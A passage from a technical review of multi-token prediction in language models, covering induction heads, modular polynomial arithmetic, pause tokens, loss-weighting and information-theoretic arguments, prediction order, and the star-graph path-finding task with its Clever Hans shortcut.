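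In the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced induction heads about two or three layers closer to the input. "Earlier" refers to this difference in layers. The experiment measured attention heads only at the end of training, so it could not determine whether they formed sooner. At 1 billion parameters the pattern reversed, and the model trained only on natural text had induction heads in earlier layers. Of its selected attention heads, 12 had positive copying scores, compared with 6 in the snippet model.

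Training with snippets did not improve the finished models. Their average on 14 standard benchmarks was nearly unchanged, and their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was worse at every size. At the largest size, the natural-text model was clearly better on 19 simple tasks that require inferring a rule from examples, such as capitalising a word.

| Parameters | Perplexity: natural text | Perplexity: with snippets | Ablation effect: natural text | Ablation effect: with snippets |
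|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 21.8 | 25.8 | −22.6% | −4.9% |
| 500 million | 16.0 | 17.9 | −14.6% | −10.3% |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | −19.5% | −14.5% |

*Lower perplexity is better. The ablation effect is the relative change in the average score on the 19 tasks after removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer.*

The ablations suggest that the natural-text models depended more on a few induction heads, while the snippet models had more redundancy. But the individual percentages are noisy. Removing random attention heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%. The higher perplexity may simply be because the snippets replaced natural text within a fixed budget.

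So if multi-token prediction produced stronger induction heads, that would not by itself show that the second target had made a better model. Measurements at the end of training can also miss earlier changes. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three published models with roughly 1 billion parameters through training. Induction appeared after about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and 10 billion in OLMo 1B, but the attention heads responsible for it changed substantially afterwards, and some of the dominant ones lost the induction pattern altogether.

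### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The number of induction heads is a poor guide to how well a model copies if its architecture has another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with versions with a built-in copying module. In a test with 64 random tokens repeated once, the modified models had 4 induction heads and the ordinary ones had 13 to 15. The modified models still copied random sequences better.

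*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that four large models of the usual design also have more than one kind of induction. Token-level induction heads work as described so far. Concept-level induction heads attend to the end of a word that spans several tokens, where models tend to store its meaning. The experimenters found these heads by copying an attention head's output from a prompt where the word had appeared before into one where it had not. They then measured whether this raised the probability of the token after next, which was the word's second token.

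Ablating the token-level induction heads in Llama-2-7B left the model unable to copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Ablating the concept-level ones made it worse at translation and synonyms without stopping it from copying verbatim. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases, since either kind of head was enough. When the experimenters removed 32 token-level heads and prompted the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

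Gloeckle and colleagues' invented names mainly test token-level induction. It is unclear how token-level and concept-level heads are related during training. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept-level heads had earlier scored highly for token-level copying, which suggests that concept-level heads can develop from token-level ones, but Pythia-6.9B showed no clear pattern of this kind. The model in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* also developed concept-level heads, even though its training removed most of the incentive to copy tokens. A delay in token-level induction therefore need not prevent a model from learning to copy meanings.

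## Does multi-token prediction help with multi-step arithmetic?

Multi-token prediction raised accuracy on a polynomial arithmetic task that Gloeckle and colleagues designed as a harder test of reasoning from context than induction. The gains appeared at every level of difficulty, and also in models with 100 million parameters, a size at which two-token training no longer helped with invented names. How the models reach their answers is unknown.

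### Polynomials with five coefficients

Each polynomial in the task has five coefficients, one for each power of $X$ from $X^0$ to $X^4$, and each coefficient is a whole number from 0 to 6. Arithmetic on the coefficients is modulo 7, so $5 + 4$ gives 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. Terms in $X^5$ or higher powers equal zero. This system, written $\mathbb{F}_7[X]/(X^5)$, contains $7^5 = 16{,}807$ polynomials.

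Here is one product:

$$(2+3X)(1+X^4) = 2 + 3X + 2X^4 + 3X^5 = 2 + 3X + 2X^4.$$

In general, if the two factors have coefficients $a_i$ and $b_i$, the coefficient of $X^k$ in the product is

$$c_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\, b_{k-i} \pmod 7.$$

The constant term takes one multiplication and the coefficient of $X^4$ takes five, so the whole product takes 15. Unlike ordinary long multiplication, the calculation has no carries, and each coefficient can be computed without knowing the others.

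The other operations are addition, negation and composition, which puts one polynomial in place of $X$ in another. A two-operation expression could take the product above and substitute it into $1 + X^2$:

$$1 + (2+3X+2X^4)^2 = 5 + 5X + 2X^2 + X^4.$$

The correct answer is 5, 5, 2, 0, 1. The first step gives 2, 3, 0, 0, 2, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a model that works step by step has to compute and store it internally. If the model got only the constant term of this product wrong, getting 3 instead of 2, its final answer would be 3, 4, 2, 0, 5, with three of the five coefficients wrong.

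### Gains at every difficulty

The training expressions had one to five operations, with each number equally likely. The test expressions had up to ten, so those with six or more were longer than any in training. For each number of operations, Gloeckle and colleagues used a fixed set of 2,000 test expressions and greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. They compared next-token, two-token and four-token training, with two runs of each. The models had 30 million or 100 million parameters and trained on 26.2 billion tokens.

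A model cannot do well on this task by memorising questions. Even a single multiplication has about 282 million possible pairs of factors, and a product of three polynomials has 4.7 trillion possible inputs. Gloeckle and colleagues wanted models too small to memorise their training data because large language models are also too small to memorise theirs.

Multi-token training improved accuracy on expressions within the training range and on longer ones. Gloeckle and colleagues call the gains on longer expressions impressive but acknowledge that accuracy on them remained low. They published the results only as curves, without exact values.

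Changing the objective also helped more than increasing the model size from 30 million to 100 million parameters. The larger models also had a context of 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024, but this probably had little effect on the comparison because a single expression takes up only a small part of either context.

The multi-token models' better results are more surprising because these models may have had fewer layers for predicting the next token. If the equal-parameter rule applied here, the 100-million-parameter model had 14 such layers with next-token training but only 11 with four-token training. Depth should help in this task because the outer calculation in a nested operation needs the inner result, and the model must finish both before it outputs the last coefficient.

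The test set has enough expressions to measure each trained model's score with a 95% margin of error of at most about 2.2 percentage points. The small number of runs is again the weaker point. The consistency across the ten difficulty levels adds less evidence than it might seem to, because the same few trained models produced all the scores.

### How far beyond training the models generalised

Some of the longer expressions are easier than their number of operations suggests, because negation only changes the sign of each coefficient. Gloeckle and colleagues sampled the operations uniformly. If each operation is an independent draw from the four, about 82% of six-operation expressions contain at least one negation, which leaves no more than five additions, multiplications and compositions. That is within the training range. Only about 8% of ten-operation expressions have so few. The results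 at the longest lengths are therefore better evidence of generalisation than those just beyond the training range.

Accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct answer, which Gloeckle and colleagues do not define beyond saying that the task is to return the coefficients. If all five coefficients have to be right, a random guess succeeds once in 16,807 attempts, and even 5% accuracy would be far above chance. If each coefficient is scored separately, guessing gives about 14%, and a model could do somewhat better by favouring zeros. For instance, the constant term of a product of two random polynomials is zero about 27% of the time, because it is zero whenever either factor's constant term is zero.

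The shape of the decline would help to explain the low scores. Suppose that a model carries out each operation correctly with probability $q$, and that one mistake spoils the answer. Its accuracy on $m$ operations is then roughly

$$A(m) = q^m.$$

With $q = 0.95$, this gives 77% at five operations, 74% at six and 60% at ten. A much sharper fall between five and six would suggest that the model had learned something specific to the training lengths. But it might also have learned a sound procedure and have too few layers to apply it to six operations.

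Later work on a different arithmetic problem found smaller gains. In the Countdown task, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. From 11, 14, 40 and 97, for example, it can reach 19 as $(97-40)/(14-11)$. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 85 million parameters on a million such problems and averaged three runs for each objective. The best accuracy during training was 60.27% with next-token prediction, 60.36% with two-token prediction, and between 62.09% and 64.93% when predicting three to seven tokens.

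The two results could have different causes, because Countdown depends heavily on searching for the right combination, while in the polynomial task every operation is given. The architecture also differed, since Huang and colleagues used simple linear prediction heads instead of transformer layers.

### The computation-sharing hypothesis

Gloeckle and colleagues considered whether multi-token prediction helps models use their computation more efficiently. Some tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a partly written word, while others may require answering an exam question. A transformer puts every position through the same number of layers, so easy positions have computation to spare. Predicting several tokens at once encourages the model to share information between neighbouring positions. The computation-sharing hypothesis is that this teaches the model to use spare computation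 at easy positions to prepare for harder tokens ahead.

If multi-token training teaches models to share computation across positions, multi-token models should make better use of extra positions, and their lead over next-token models should grow. To test this, the researchers inserted pause tokens between the question and the equals sign that begins the answer. Pause tokens have no content, but each one gives the model another position at which to compute after it has read the whole expression. One version of the task had five pause tokens and another had ten, in both training and testing.

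Multi-token models still did better across difficulties and at both sizes, but Gloeckle and colleagues saw no strong evidence that the gap had widened or narrowed. They concluded that they could not tell from the experiment whether the hypothesis was true.

The set-up seems to have favored multi-token training. The table shows the targets around the end of five pause tokens for the worked example, whose answer is 5, 5, 2, 0, 1. It assumes that each coefficient is one token and that the training loss covers the pause positions.

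| Position | Target in next-token prediction | Targets in four-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Third pause | pause | pause, pause, =, 5 |
| Fourth pause | pause | pause, =, 5, 5 |
| Fifth pause | = | =, 5, 5, 2 |
| = | 5 | 5, 5, 2, 0 |

In four-token prediction, six targets at the pause positions are coefficients of the answer, so the loss there directly trains the model to start the calculation. In next-token prediction, the targets at these positions are trivial, so the model can learn to calculate there only through the loss at later positions that attend to them. On these assumptions, the unchanged gap is slight evidence against the hypothesis.

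However, pause tokens may be the wrong kind of help for this task. *Think before you speak* (2023) points out that a transformer processes them in parallel, so they add no serial steps, and compares their effect to adding attention heads rather than layers. Chain-of-thought reasoning does allow longer serial computation, because the model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes pause tokens as allowing wider computation and notes that they are strictly less expressive than chain of thought.

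In the polynomial task, the extra positions that pauses add could divide up the 15 multiplications in a product, but they could not allow a longer chain of nested operations. If depth limits accuracy, pauses would do little for either objective, and the gap between them would stay the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. It would be useful to check whether pauses improved accuracy at all, but Gloeckle and colleagues discuss only the difference between the objectives.

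The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Testing the hypothesis means comparing two gaps, each a difference between two averages of two runs. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the gap would have to change by nearly 6 points to stand out clearly from the noise.

### Extra whitespace in code prompts

In a second test, Gloeckle and colleagues used pauses that occur naturally in text. They added newlines, or spaces and newlines, to the prompts of three programming benchmarks and measured how the scores changed.

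| Added whitespace | Benchmark | Change, next-token model | Change, four-token model | Four-token advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newlines only | APPS/Intro | +0.79 | +0.69 | −0.10 |
| Newlines only | HumanEval | −0.26 | +0.10 | +0.36 |
| Newlines only | MBPP | +0.03 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Spaces and newlines | APPS/Intro | +0.21 | +0.34 | +0.13 |
| Spaces and newlines | HumanEval | −0.72 | −0.16 | +0.56 |
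| Spaces and newlines | MBPP | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.04 |
| Average of all six | | −0.01 | +0.14 | +0.15 |

Gloeckle and colleagues call the four-token model's advantage slight and its effect marginal, but even that may overstate it, because the average difference comes entirely from HumanEval. There, added whitespace mostly made both models worse, and the four-token model lost less or gained a little. On the other two benchmarks, the differences almost exactly cancel out. A model less sensitive to odd formatting would produce the same pattern without using the whitespace to compute anything.

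### Evidence of an algorithm

Higher accuracy alone does not show that a model has learned to do the operations one by one. It might handle some combinations of operations well and others badly, or be better at particular coefficients. Gloeckle and colleagues did not identify a circuit for polynomial arithmetic under any training objective, but they take the results as a sign that multi-token training makes it easier to form circuits that detect conflicts between earlier and later predictions. Such a circuit might lower the probability of a token that leads to a bad outcome several steps later. This seems unlikely to help with polynomials, because the question determines every coefficient and a wrong first coefficient does not make the second one wrong.

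For stronger evidence, researchers could first train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the intermediate results from each model's residual stream before the answer begins. In the worked example, these are the coefficients 2, 3, 0, 0, 2. If probes succeeded only on the multi-token models, this would suggest that multi-token training had taught them to compute the inner product. The coefficients might still have no effect on the answer, so the next step would be to alter them in the residual stream and check whether the answer changes.

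An intervention could replace the model's internal representation of the constant term 2 with the representation of 3, without changing the question. If the model uses this value in the second operation, its output should change from 5, 5, 2, 0, 1 to 3, 4, 2, 0, 5. An unchanged answer would suggest that the model computes the answer another way or keeps a second copy of the value. If the intervention worked reliably across many expressions, including ones longer than any in training, it would be good evidence of a general step-by-step procedure. Running it on matched next-token and multi-token models would then show what the change in objective contributed.

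In ordinary multiplication of two four-digit numbers, each digit of the answer depends on many products of individual digits, and a running sum captures what the model needs from them. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that a two-layer model reached 99% accuracy when trained with an added loss for predicting this sum at every digit of the answer, while a 12-layer model failed under standard fine-tuning.

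A similar loss for polynomials would train the model to predict the result of each inner operation. Multi-token prediction adds only targets that appear in the text, and the inner results never appear in the text for this task. Any help it gives with the inner steps must therefore come indirectly, from training the model to predict the coefficients of the final answer earlier.

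## Why might predicting later tokens help the next one?

Multi-token prediction may help because it gives more weight in the loss to tokens that shape what follows. It may also help because a later token is sometimes easier to work out first and then narrows down the earlier one. Gloeckle and colleagues propose both ideas as speculation. Neither would matter to an ideal model with unlimited capacity and data, because its best next-token predictions would be the same with or without the later targets. Any benefit must therefore come from how training finds a solution, how much data it needs, or how a limited model uses its capacity.

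### Extra weight on choice points

Some tokens, such as one of two synonyms, can vary without affecting the rest of a text. A choice point is a token that constrains much of what follows, such as the start of a final answer. When a model generates text, a mistake at a choice point can spoil the result even if every later prediction is good. Gloeckle and colleagues call this derailing, and they argue that multi-token prediction gives choice points more weight during training.

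In the sequence 1 2 3 4 5 A B C D, every step is easy to predict except the one from 5 to A, where the sequence could have gone another way. B, C and D follow automatically once A has appeared, but until then they are as hard to predict as A. The table shows how many targets in four-token prediction depend on that choice.

| Current token | Targets | Targets that depend on the choice |
|---|---|---|
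| 2 | 3, 4, 5, A | 1 |
| 3 | 4, 5, A, B | 2 |
| 4 | 5, A, B, C | 3 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | 4 |

The total is 10. With $n$ targets per position, the last $n$ positions before the choice have 1, 2 and so on up to $n$ such targets, which gives

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

After a choice between synonyms, the text continues in the same way whichever word is chosen. Only the word itself is hard to predict, and it is a target $n$ times, so its weight is $n$. For $n = 4$, the choice point has a weight of 10 and the synonym has a weight of 4, while next-token prediction gives both a weight of 1. Four-token prediction therefore weights the choice point 2.5 times as heavily as the synonym.

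This count treats every loss term as equally important, whatever the size of its gradient. It also assumes that the window contains only one choice, which completely determines at least the next $n-1$ tokens. If the choice determines only one token, as "New" does in "New York", the weight for $n = 4$ falls from 10 to 7. If its consequences appear only after the window ends, as can easily happen with a wrong sign early in a proof, the weight is 4, the same as for a synonym.

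Gloeckle and colleagues give the choice of a variable name as an example of an inconsequential decision, but multi-token prediction gives that choice more weight if the name appears again within the next few tokens. The weight depends on how well a token predicts the tokens right after it, which is only loosely related to how much the token matters.

In the children's stories, two-token prediction tripled the number of loss terms that retrieval lowers for a common two-token name. This matches the formula, which gives $n(n+1)/2 = 3$ for $n = 2$. The formula is less useful for polynomial arithmetic, where one coefficient of the answer rarely determines the next, so each coefficient has roughly the same weight as any other token. Multi-token training still raised accuracy on arithmetic, so extra weight on choice points cannot be the whole explanation.

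A direct test would keep next-token prediction and multiply the loss on choice points by 2.5. If the benefit comes from the weighting, this should reproduce most of it. *Patterning* showed that reweighting tokens can make an induction circuit form sooner, but Gloeckle and colleagues did not compare their method with a reweighted next-token loss.

### Information that two tokens share

A second argument from Gloeckle and colleagues uses information theory. Let $X$ be the next token and $Y$ the one after it, both given the text so far. The entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known, and the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the difference between the two. Because mutual information is symmetric,

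$$H(X) = H(X \mid Y) + I(X;Y), \qquad H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y),$$

and adding the two equations gives

$$H(X) + H(Y) = H(X \mid Y) + 2I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X).$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ appears once in $H(X)$, the entropy relevant to next-token prediction, and twice in $H(X) + H(Y)$, the sum relevant to two-token prediction. Gloeckle and colleagues leave out $H(Y \mid X)$ because it is the ordinary next-token entropy at the following position, and conclude that two-token prediction doubles the importance of the information $X$ and $Y$ share. The table shows two cases in which $X$ is a fair coin.

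| | $H(X \mid Y)$ | $I(X;Y)$ | $H(Y \mid X)$ | $H(X)$ | $H(X)+H(Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ repeats $X$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $Y$ is constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Next-token prediction gives both coins the same importance, while two-token prediction gives twice as much to the coin that determines what comes next.

The factor of two depends on leaving out $H(Y \mid X)$. This term is the next position's $H(X)$, so it contains mutual information of its own. If we include it and add up all positions in a long text, the total is

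$$\sum \big[\,2H(X \mid Y) + 3I(X;Y)\,\big],$$

apart from small effects at the edges. The ratio is then 3 to 2, the same as for a choice point and a synonym when $n = 2$. The information argument is therefore the choice-point argument in a more general form, which also covers tokens that only partly determine their successors.

These entropies are properties of the text, so training cannot lower them. In an appendix, Gloeckle and colleagues derive a version for the model's actual loss, which replaces $I(X;Y)$ with relative mutual information. When pairs of tokens are compressed using the model's predictions, this is the number of extra bits per pair that a code needs if it treats $X$ and $Y$ as independent, compared with a code based on the model's joint prediction. They interpret a small value as a sign that the model has used the connection between the tokens.

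However, the value can also be small because the model has not learned how the tokens are related. When $Y$ repeats a fair coin $X$, a perfect model's joint code takes 1 bit per pair and its independent code takes 2, so the relative mutual information is 1. If a model treats the tokens as independent, both codes take 2 bits and the relative mutual information is 0. The two models have the same loss on the two targets and differ only in the ordinary next-token loss at the following position.

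*Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) gives a longer example of the same problem. A sequence starts with three random bits, and a fourth random bit determines whether the next three repeat them or invert them. Before the fourth bit appears, each of the later bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so parallel prediction heads can predict them as well as possible even if the trunk no longer encodes the first three bits. Next-token prediction still rewards retaining those bits once the fourth is known, but the extra targets add no incentive to retain them before then.

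The second target helps when the context contains evidence that the model has not yet learned to use. Suppose the earlier text makes heads 90% likely, but the model still gives it 50%. Its loss on $X$ is then 0.53 bits higher than it needs to be. If $Y$ repeats $X$, the second target adds another 0.53 bits that the model can remove by learning to use the evidence. If $Y$ is constant, the second target adds nothing. If the coin is truly random, giving it more weight in the loss doesn't help, because the context contains no evidence about the outcome.

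The extra weight also depends on the parallel design. In DeepSeek's sequential design, the module that predicts $Y$ receives the correct $X$ as input, so the sum is $H(X) + H(Y \mid X)$, without the second copy of the mutual information. In the earlier sequence, B is easy to predict once A is in the input, so the choice point has a weight of 4, like any other token.

Teoh used the sequential design in his main experiments, with three extra targets. After fine-tuning on code, his 1.2-billion-parameter multi-token model solved 31.7% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark with 16 attempts at each, while the next-token model solved 28.9%. If that gain is real, extra weight on choice points is unlikely to have caused it. But the scores have no error bars, and the multi-token model did slightly worse on the MATH-500 benchmark after fine-tuning on mathematics.

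### Predicting a later token first

The probability of two tokens is the same in whichever order we calculate it:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y).$$

One order can still be easier to learn than the other. Gloeckle and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence by the German poet Friedrich Hölderlin, "Wie konnten auch Worte meiner durstenden Seele genügen?" (roughly, "How could words be enough for my thirsty soul?"). The final verb, "genügen", takes a dative object, and the noun "Seele" is feminine. Together they determine the form of "meiner" ("my"), which affects the ending of "durstenden" ("thirsty"). These words are easiest to work out in the order "genügen", "Seele", "meiner", "durstenden", but the model has to output "meiner" first.

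If each word is one token, four-token prediction at "Worte" has the next four words as targets. The loss therefore trains the trunk to represent the verb and the noun before the model predicts the form of "meiner". Two-token prediction would reach only as far as "durstenden".

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) show more generally in *The Factorization Curse* that the order of prediction affects what a model learns. They say a model suffers from the factorization curse if the probability it gives a sequence depends on the order in which it predicts the tokens. In one experiment, they trained models on pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long, and on some of the possible queries. On new queries, next-token models always retrieved the value from its key but never the key from its value. Adding token-reversed copies of the text did not help, because this also reversed the tokens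 inside each key and value.

A model trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens, with anywhere from none to all of the sequence hidden, answered every query in both directions. The difference from next-token models was much smaller on questions from Wikipedia. At 100 million parameters, a model of this kind answered 7.9% of backward questions, compared with 4.3% for a next-token model, but it did worse on forward questions (11% against 14%).

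Kitouni and colleagues regard predicting several future tokens, without the correct earlier ones as input, as an intermediate step between next-token prediction and training that does not depend on order. However, standard multi-token prediction provides only part of what the reverse order requires. It trains the model to predict $Y$ before seeing $X$, but never to predict $X$ with $Y$ as input, because the input still runs from left to right. The model has to learn that step inside its own layers, so there is little reason to expect multi-token prediction to fix the backward queries.

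Gloeckle and colleagues tested a model that predicts tokens in reverse order, starting with the most distant. Each prediction head passes its output to the head for the preceding token, so the next-token prediction can draw on the predictions for all the later tokens. With 7 billion parameters and four target tokens, this model solved 30.8% of the problems in the MBPP programming benchmark on a single attempt. A model that predicted the four tokens in parallel solved 33.8%, and one trained to predict only the next token solved 30.0%. On HumanEval, the reverse-order model did worse than both.

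Under the equal-parameter rule, the reverse-order model used three more layers than the parallel model to predict the next token, so a lack of depth cannot explain its lower scores. Those scores are evidence against the idea that multi-token prediction helps with code mainly by making later tokens available first. The evidence is not decisive, because the parallel model's trunk may already compute later tokens first where that is useful, and code may contain few patterns like the German one.

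The evidence is better for tasks that require planning. Huang and colleagues tested small models on 3-SAT, which involves assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a logical formula holds. Accuracy was 10.4% with next-token prediction, 28.2% with two-token prediction and 87.5% with seven-token prediction. The value of an early variable often depends on constraints that involve later ones, so it may help to work out the later values first. But an early mistake can also make the formula impossible to satisfy, so the gain could also come from extra weight on choice points. The evidence for working out later tokens first is clearer in their path-finding models, where attention patterns suggest that the model starts from the goal and works backwards.

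### Why the best next-token prediction stays the same

Let $p_{t,i}$ be the true distribution of the token $i$ places after position $t$, given the text up to $t$, and let $q_{t,i}$ be the model's prediction. Averaged over unlimited data, the loss is

$$\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ H(p_{t,i}) + D(p_{t,i} \,\|\, q_{t,i}) \big],$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the prediction matches the true distribution and positive otherwise. A model with unlimited capacity can make every $D$ zero at once. Its next-token prediction is then $p_{t,1}$, exactly as it would be with next-token prediction alone. Giving some terms more weight makes no difference, because each term is already as small as possible.

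A perfect next-token model also contains everything it needs to predict later tokens. To predict the token after next, it can consider every possible next token in turn:

$$P(Y) = \sum_x P(X = x)\,P(Y \mid X = x).$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the sum has 32,000 terms for the token after next and about a billion for the one after that, so the calculation soon becomes impractical. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) reports that when ordinary next-token models predict later tokens this way, larger models do better. Next-token prediction could therefore, in principle, learn all the information that the later targets supply, but training on those targets may still teach the model to have that information ready in a single pass.

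The mismatch between training and generation also matters only because real models make mistakes, which can derail the text they generate. If every next-token distribution were exact, sampling one token at a time would produce text with exactly the right distribution, even after training with teacher forcing.

This objection weakens the choice-point and information arguments. Extra weight can still matter while a model is learning, or when it has too little capacity to predict everything well. The objection has less effect on the prediction-order argument, which is about which computation is easier to learn. Huang and colleagues proved that a small transformer can represent a solution to their path-finding task, but that next-token training initially moves it in the wrong direction, while the second target trains its first layer directly. Both objectives can use the same network, so next-token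 training fails there because of optimisation. The computation-sharing hypothesis would also have to work through optimisation or limited capacity.

The objection also does not rule out differences on inputs unlike those in training. Two models could perfectly fit unlimited polynomial expressions with up to five operations and still handle expressions with six differently, so the objective could affect which model training produces.

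### What the explanations predict about size and data

If later targets compete with the next token for limited capacity, they should make average next-token predictions worse, and this effect should shrink as models grow. Teoh's perplexities on educational web text fit this prediction. His multi-token models kept the full trunk and added small modules, so missing layers cannot explain the worse predictions.

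| Parameters | Next-token model | Multi-token model | Increase | Share of the increase removed by Teoh's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 15.23 | 15.98 | 4.9% | 4% |
| 332 million | 13.07 | 13.60 | 4.0% | 10% |
| 689 million | 11.44 | 11.83 | 3.4% | 28% |
| 1.2 billion | 10.57 | 10.89 | 3.0% | 47% |

*Next-token perplexity, where lower is better. The last two columns are calculated from Teoh's results.*

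The last column shows how much of the harm to next-token prediction disappears when Teoh keeps the noisy part of the later targets' gradient out of the trunk. That part makes up about 80% of the gradient the later targets send to the trunk. Removing it makes little difference in the smallest model, where competition for capacity plausibly causes most of the harm. At 1.2 billion parameters, removing it eliminates almost half of the harm. Ahn and colleagues found a similar effect with their own method, which predicts later tokens jointly. In a 162-million-parameter model, the next-token loss rose from 3.062 to 3.100 with one extra target and to 3.119 with four.

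Whether small models benefit less than large ones depends on the task. *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (2025) proposes that small models benefit less because they struggle from the start with dependencies between several tokens, so it explores a schedule that begins with next-token prediction and gradually adds targets. Gloeckle and colleagues' results on code agree with this explanation. Four-token prediction lowered the single-attempt score on MBPP from 1.8% to 1.0% at 300 million parameters but raised it from 26.0% to 30.5% at 13 billion. In the children's stories, however, the smallest models gained and the larger ones did not.

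Both results make sense if later targets help most when a model is large enough to learn a skill but has not yet learned it from next-token training. A model with a few million parameters can learn to copy a name, while writing a correct program may require billions. If so, the gains on code should eventually shrink too, as models see more data. Gloeckle and colleagues found some sign of this at 7 billion parameters. The four-token model's lead on MBPP was 3.8 percentage points after 200 billion tokens of code and 2.4 points after a trillion, although the longer run also repeated its data about four times. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the two-token model was ahead after 200 billion tokens of ordinary text and behind after 500 billion.

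When multi-token prediction is introduced may also matter. Gloeckle and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, which had already been trained on next-token prediction, on code with four-token prediction and saw no significant improvement. They suspect that the new loss disrupted what the model had already learned. Alternatively, later targets may help mainly by influencing which circuits form early in training, which would favour an explanation based on optimisation over one based only on weighting.

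If next-token training only slows learning, the advantage of multi-token prediction should shrink with scale. The advantage should persist if next-token training instead moves a model away from a solution, since more data or parameters may not help. Huang and colleagues found both patterns in path-finding. On one kind of graph, the advantage persisted at every scale they tested, while on another it was clearest when data or model size was limited.

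## Does multi-token prediction help models find paths in graphs?

Multi-token prediction succeeds on at least one path-finding task where next-token prediction does no better than guessing. On small graphs with two paths, adding one extra prediction target per position raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. The outcome also depends on how the prompt presents the graph and how much of the answer the model sees during training, so researchers disagree about whether next-token prediction itself causes the failure.

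### One hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the star graph task as a minimal test of planning. Several paths of equal length leave one start node and never meet. The prompt lists the edges of the graph in random order, then names the start node and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from the start to the goal. In this example, two paths leave node 5:

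```
5 → 2 → 8 → 6
5 → 9 → 3 → 7
```

If the goal is 7, the prompt might list the edges as 3→7, 5→2, 8→6, 9→3, 5→9, 2→8. The correct answer is 5, 9, 3, 7. Every graph has new random labels, so a model can't tell from the label alone that 9 leads to 7.

The only hard step is the one from 5 to 9, because two edges leave 5. The easiest way to find it is to work backwards. The only edge into 7 comes from 3, and the only edge into 3 comes from 9, which is next to the start. But the answer runs from start to goal, so the model has to trace this path back before it writes 9.

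### The Clever Hans shortcut

Teacher forcing makes the rest of the path much easier to predict because the model receives the correct answer so far. To predict the node after 9, it only has to find the edge that leaves 9.

| Correct nodes in the input | Target | Simplest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | Work back from 7 through 3 |
| 5, 9 | 3 | Follow the edge that leaves 9 |
| 5, 9, 3 | 7 | Follow the edge that leaves 3 |

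Bachmann and Nagarajan named this shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. They note that something like an induction head can implement the shortcut by finding the edge that starts with 9 and copying the node after it. So the same kind of copying that completes an invented name in a story lets a model avoid planning here.

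The shortcut removes almost all of the loss. With 100 possible labels and paths of five nodes, a model that guesses labels at random has a loss of about 4.6 on each of the four nodes after the start, or 18.4 in total. A model that picks one of two paths at random and then follows the edges has a total loss of 0.69. More training data doesn't help, because the shortcut works on every new graph too.

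That leaves a single target from which the model can learn to plan, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is too little. Working backwards takes a chain of look-ups, and a mistake in any of them leads to an arbitrary node, so a mostly correct procedure does no better than guessing. Suppose each look-up has ten candidate operations. On a path of five nodes, getting from the goal to the first step takes three look-ups, which gives 1,000 combinations, and only one of them works.

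If the model also had to find the later nodes by working backwards, it could learn in stages. The node just before the goal takes one look-up, and each earlier node takes one more than the node after it. With ten candidates at each of three stages, the model would have to try at most 30 possibilities.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue formally that search time grows exponentially with the length of the path. This doesn't hold for a model already biased towards repeating one operation, because every look-up in a star graph is the same operation. For example, if there are ten candidate operations for each of three look-ups, such a model has only ten possibilities to try instead of 1,000.

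### Tests of the explanation

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They used a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained 36-layer GPT-2 large, and Mamba, an architecture without attention. On graphs with up to ten paths, all three fitted the training data but chose among the paths roughly at random when tested.

To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave each model a random neighbour of the start as its first step. The models then followed that neighbour's path to the end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Given the correct first step, the 12-layer model completed even paths of 40 nodes with very few errors. The failure therefore happens at the first step and is already present in the next-token predictions, rather than building up from small mistakes as a model generates text.

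The table gives GPT-2 large's accuracy under four kinds of training.

| Graph | Next-token | First step only | Teacherless | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

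*Path lengths include the start node. The second column gives accuracy on the first step, and the others give accuracy on the whole path.*

Training on the first step alone worked no better than training on the whole path, so the first step is hard to learn even without interference from the shortcut. Predicting the later nodes could have helped the model learn that step, but the shortcut removes this help.

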